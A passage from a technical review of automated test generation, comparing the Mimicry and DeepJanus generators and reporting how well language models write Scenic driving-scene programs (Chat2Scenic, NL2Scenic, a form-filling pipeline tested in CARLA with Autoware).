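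Mimicry, a generator built by Weißl and colleagues, uses a GAN that separates coarse features such as shape from fine ones such as colour. Its digits had higher validity than those of DeepJanus (97% compared with 83%), but people saw the original digit in only 46% of judgements, compared with 69% for DeepJanus. This is partly by design, because Mimicry searches for images halfway between two classes. Each iteration also took about 20 times as long as with DeepJanus. However, Mimicry works on image collections for which nobody has written an input model, such as ImageNet, although people recognised the original subject in only 19% of its ImageNet images.

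Learned models also make rules harder to state. Maryam and colleagues kept each latent vector within the range seen in training and found this essential for generating valid inputs. But they note that such limits are harder to interpret than the preconditions of ordinary software.

### Language models that write driving scenes

Since 2023, several groups have used language models to write scene descriptions. Many use Scenic, a programming language for driving scenes. A Scenic program can leave a speed or position open within a range, so one program can serve as an input model for many scenes. People normally write these programs by hand, so automating this step would directly reduce the work of building an input model.

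*Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this succeeds, using 123 scene descriptions from American crash data, United Nations vehicle regulations and a public driving benchmark. The system first splits a description into the road, the tested car, the other road users and the conditions for starting and stopping. The language model then writes the code for each part in turn, given the earlier code and similar existing examples.

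| Method, all with Gemini 3 Flash | Programs that ran | Average match to the description | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat2Scenic | 76% | 76% | 58% |
| ChatScene, which assembles stored code | 30% | 37% | 11% |
| NL2Scenic, which writes the whole program at once | 16% | 67% | 11% |

The combined score of 58% is the product of the first two figures, not the share of scenes that were correct. The match is an average over layers such as the road, the weather and the moving objects, each of which a person compared with the description. A scene with the right road and weather but the wrong traffic could still score 67%. What the other vehicles do is usually the most important part of a test of driving software, but Chat2Scenic scored only 58% on moving objects, compared with 91% on the road and 96% on the environment.

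*ScenicRules* (2026) reports a similar weakness in Scenic programs written from collision reports. Most had valid syntax, but errors remained, particularly in complicated spatial relations and behaviour.

The language model also needed a lot of help from people. With no guidance on Scenic, Gemini 3 Flash produced no program that ran. Scenic's rules raised the share of programs that ran to 12%, and worked examples, step-by-step instructions and retrieved code raised it to 76%. Adding the official documentation lowered it to 57%. Someone had to prepare the instructions and the collection of code, although a team can reuse them for new scenes. Each scene took 222 seconds to write, a short time for a description that can produce many tests.

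The choice of language model made a large difference in Chat2Scenic, where five open models with 20 to 30 billion parameters produced working programs only 0% to 1.6% of the time. In *David vs. Goliath*, however, Bauerfeind (2025) called mid-size open models viable and cost-effective for writing Scenic. That study introduced NL2Scenic, a dataset of 146 pairs of descriptions and programs, with 30 set aside for testing. The findings may differ because the studies used different scenes and prompts. Gao and colleagues suspect that smaller models have trouble following prompts as elaborate as the ones in Chat2Scenic.

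Letting the language model fill in a form is more reliable than asking it to write code. In *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026) gave GPT-4o mini crash reports with their sketches and had it fill in a form covering the weather, the road, each vehicle's position and behaviour, and the traffic rule that was broken. The model chose most answers from fixed lists, then checked its answers against the report. Ordinary software turned the completed form into a Scenic program, using templates for straight roads, curves, intersections and T-intersections.

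The model's output matched answers prepared by people for 100% of the environment and road fields, 98% of the vehicles' movements and 97% of the broken rules. These figures measure how accurately the model extracted information from the report, so they can't be compared with Gao and colleagues' 76%, which measures whether a program runs. The templates ensure that the road geometry is sound, much as DeepJanus's splines ensure a smooth road, but they also limit the tests to the kinds of road that people have written templates for.

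Safa and colleagues ran 2,000 variations in the simulator CARLA with the driving software Autoware, which consistently led to the intended violations, such as running a red light. Some of these violations may have been unavoidable. Someone would still have to write a check like Dynasto's for each kind of scene to find out.
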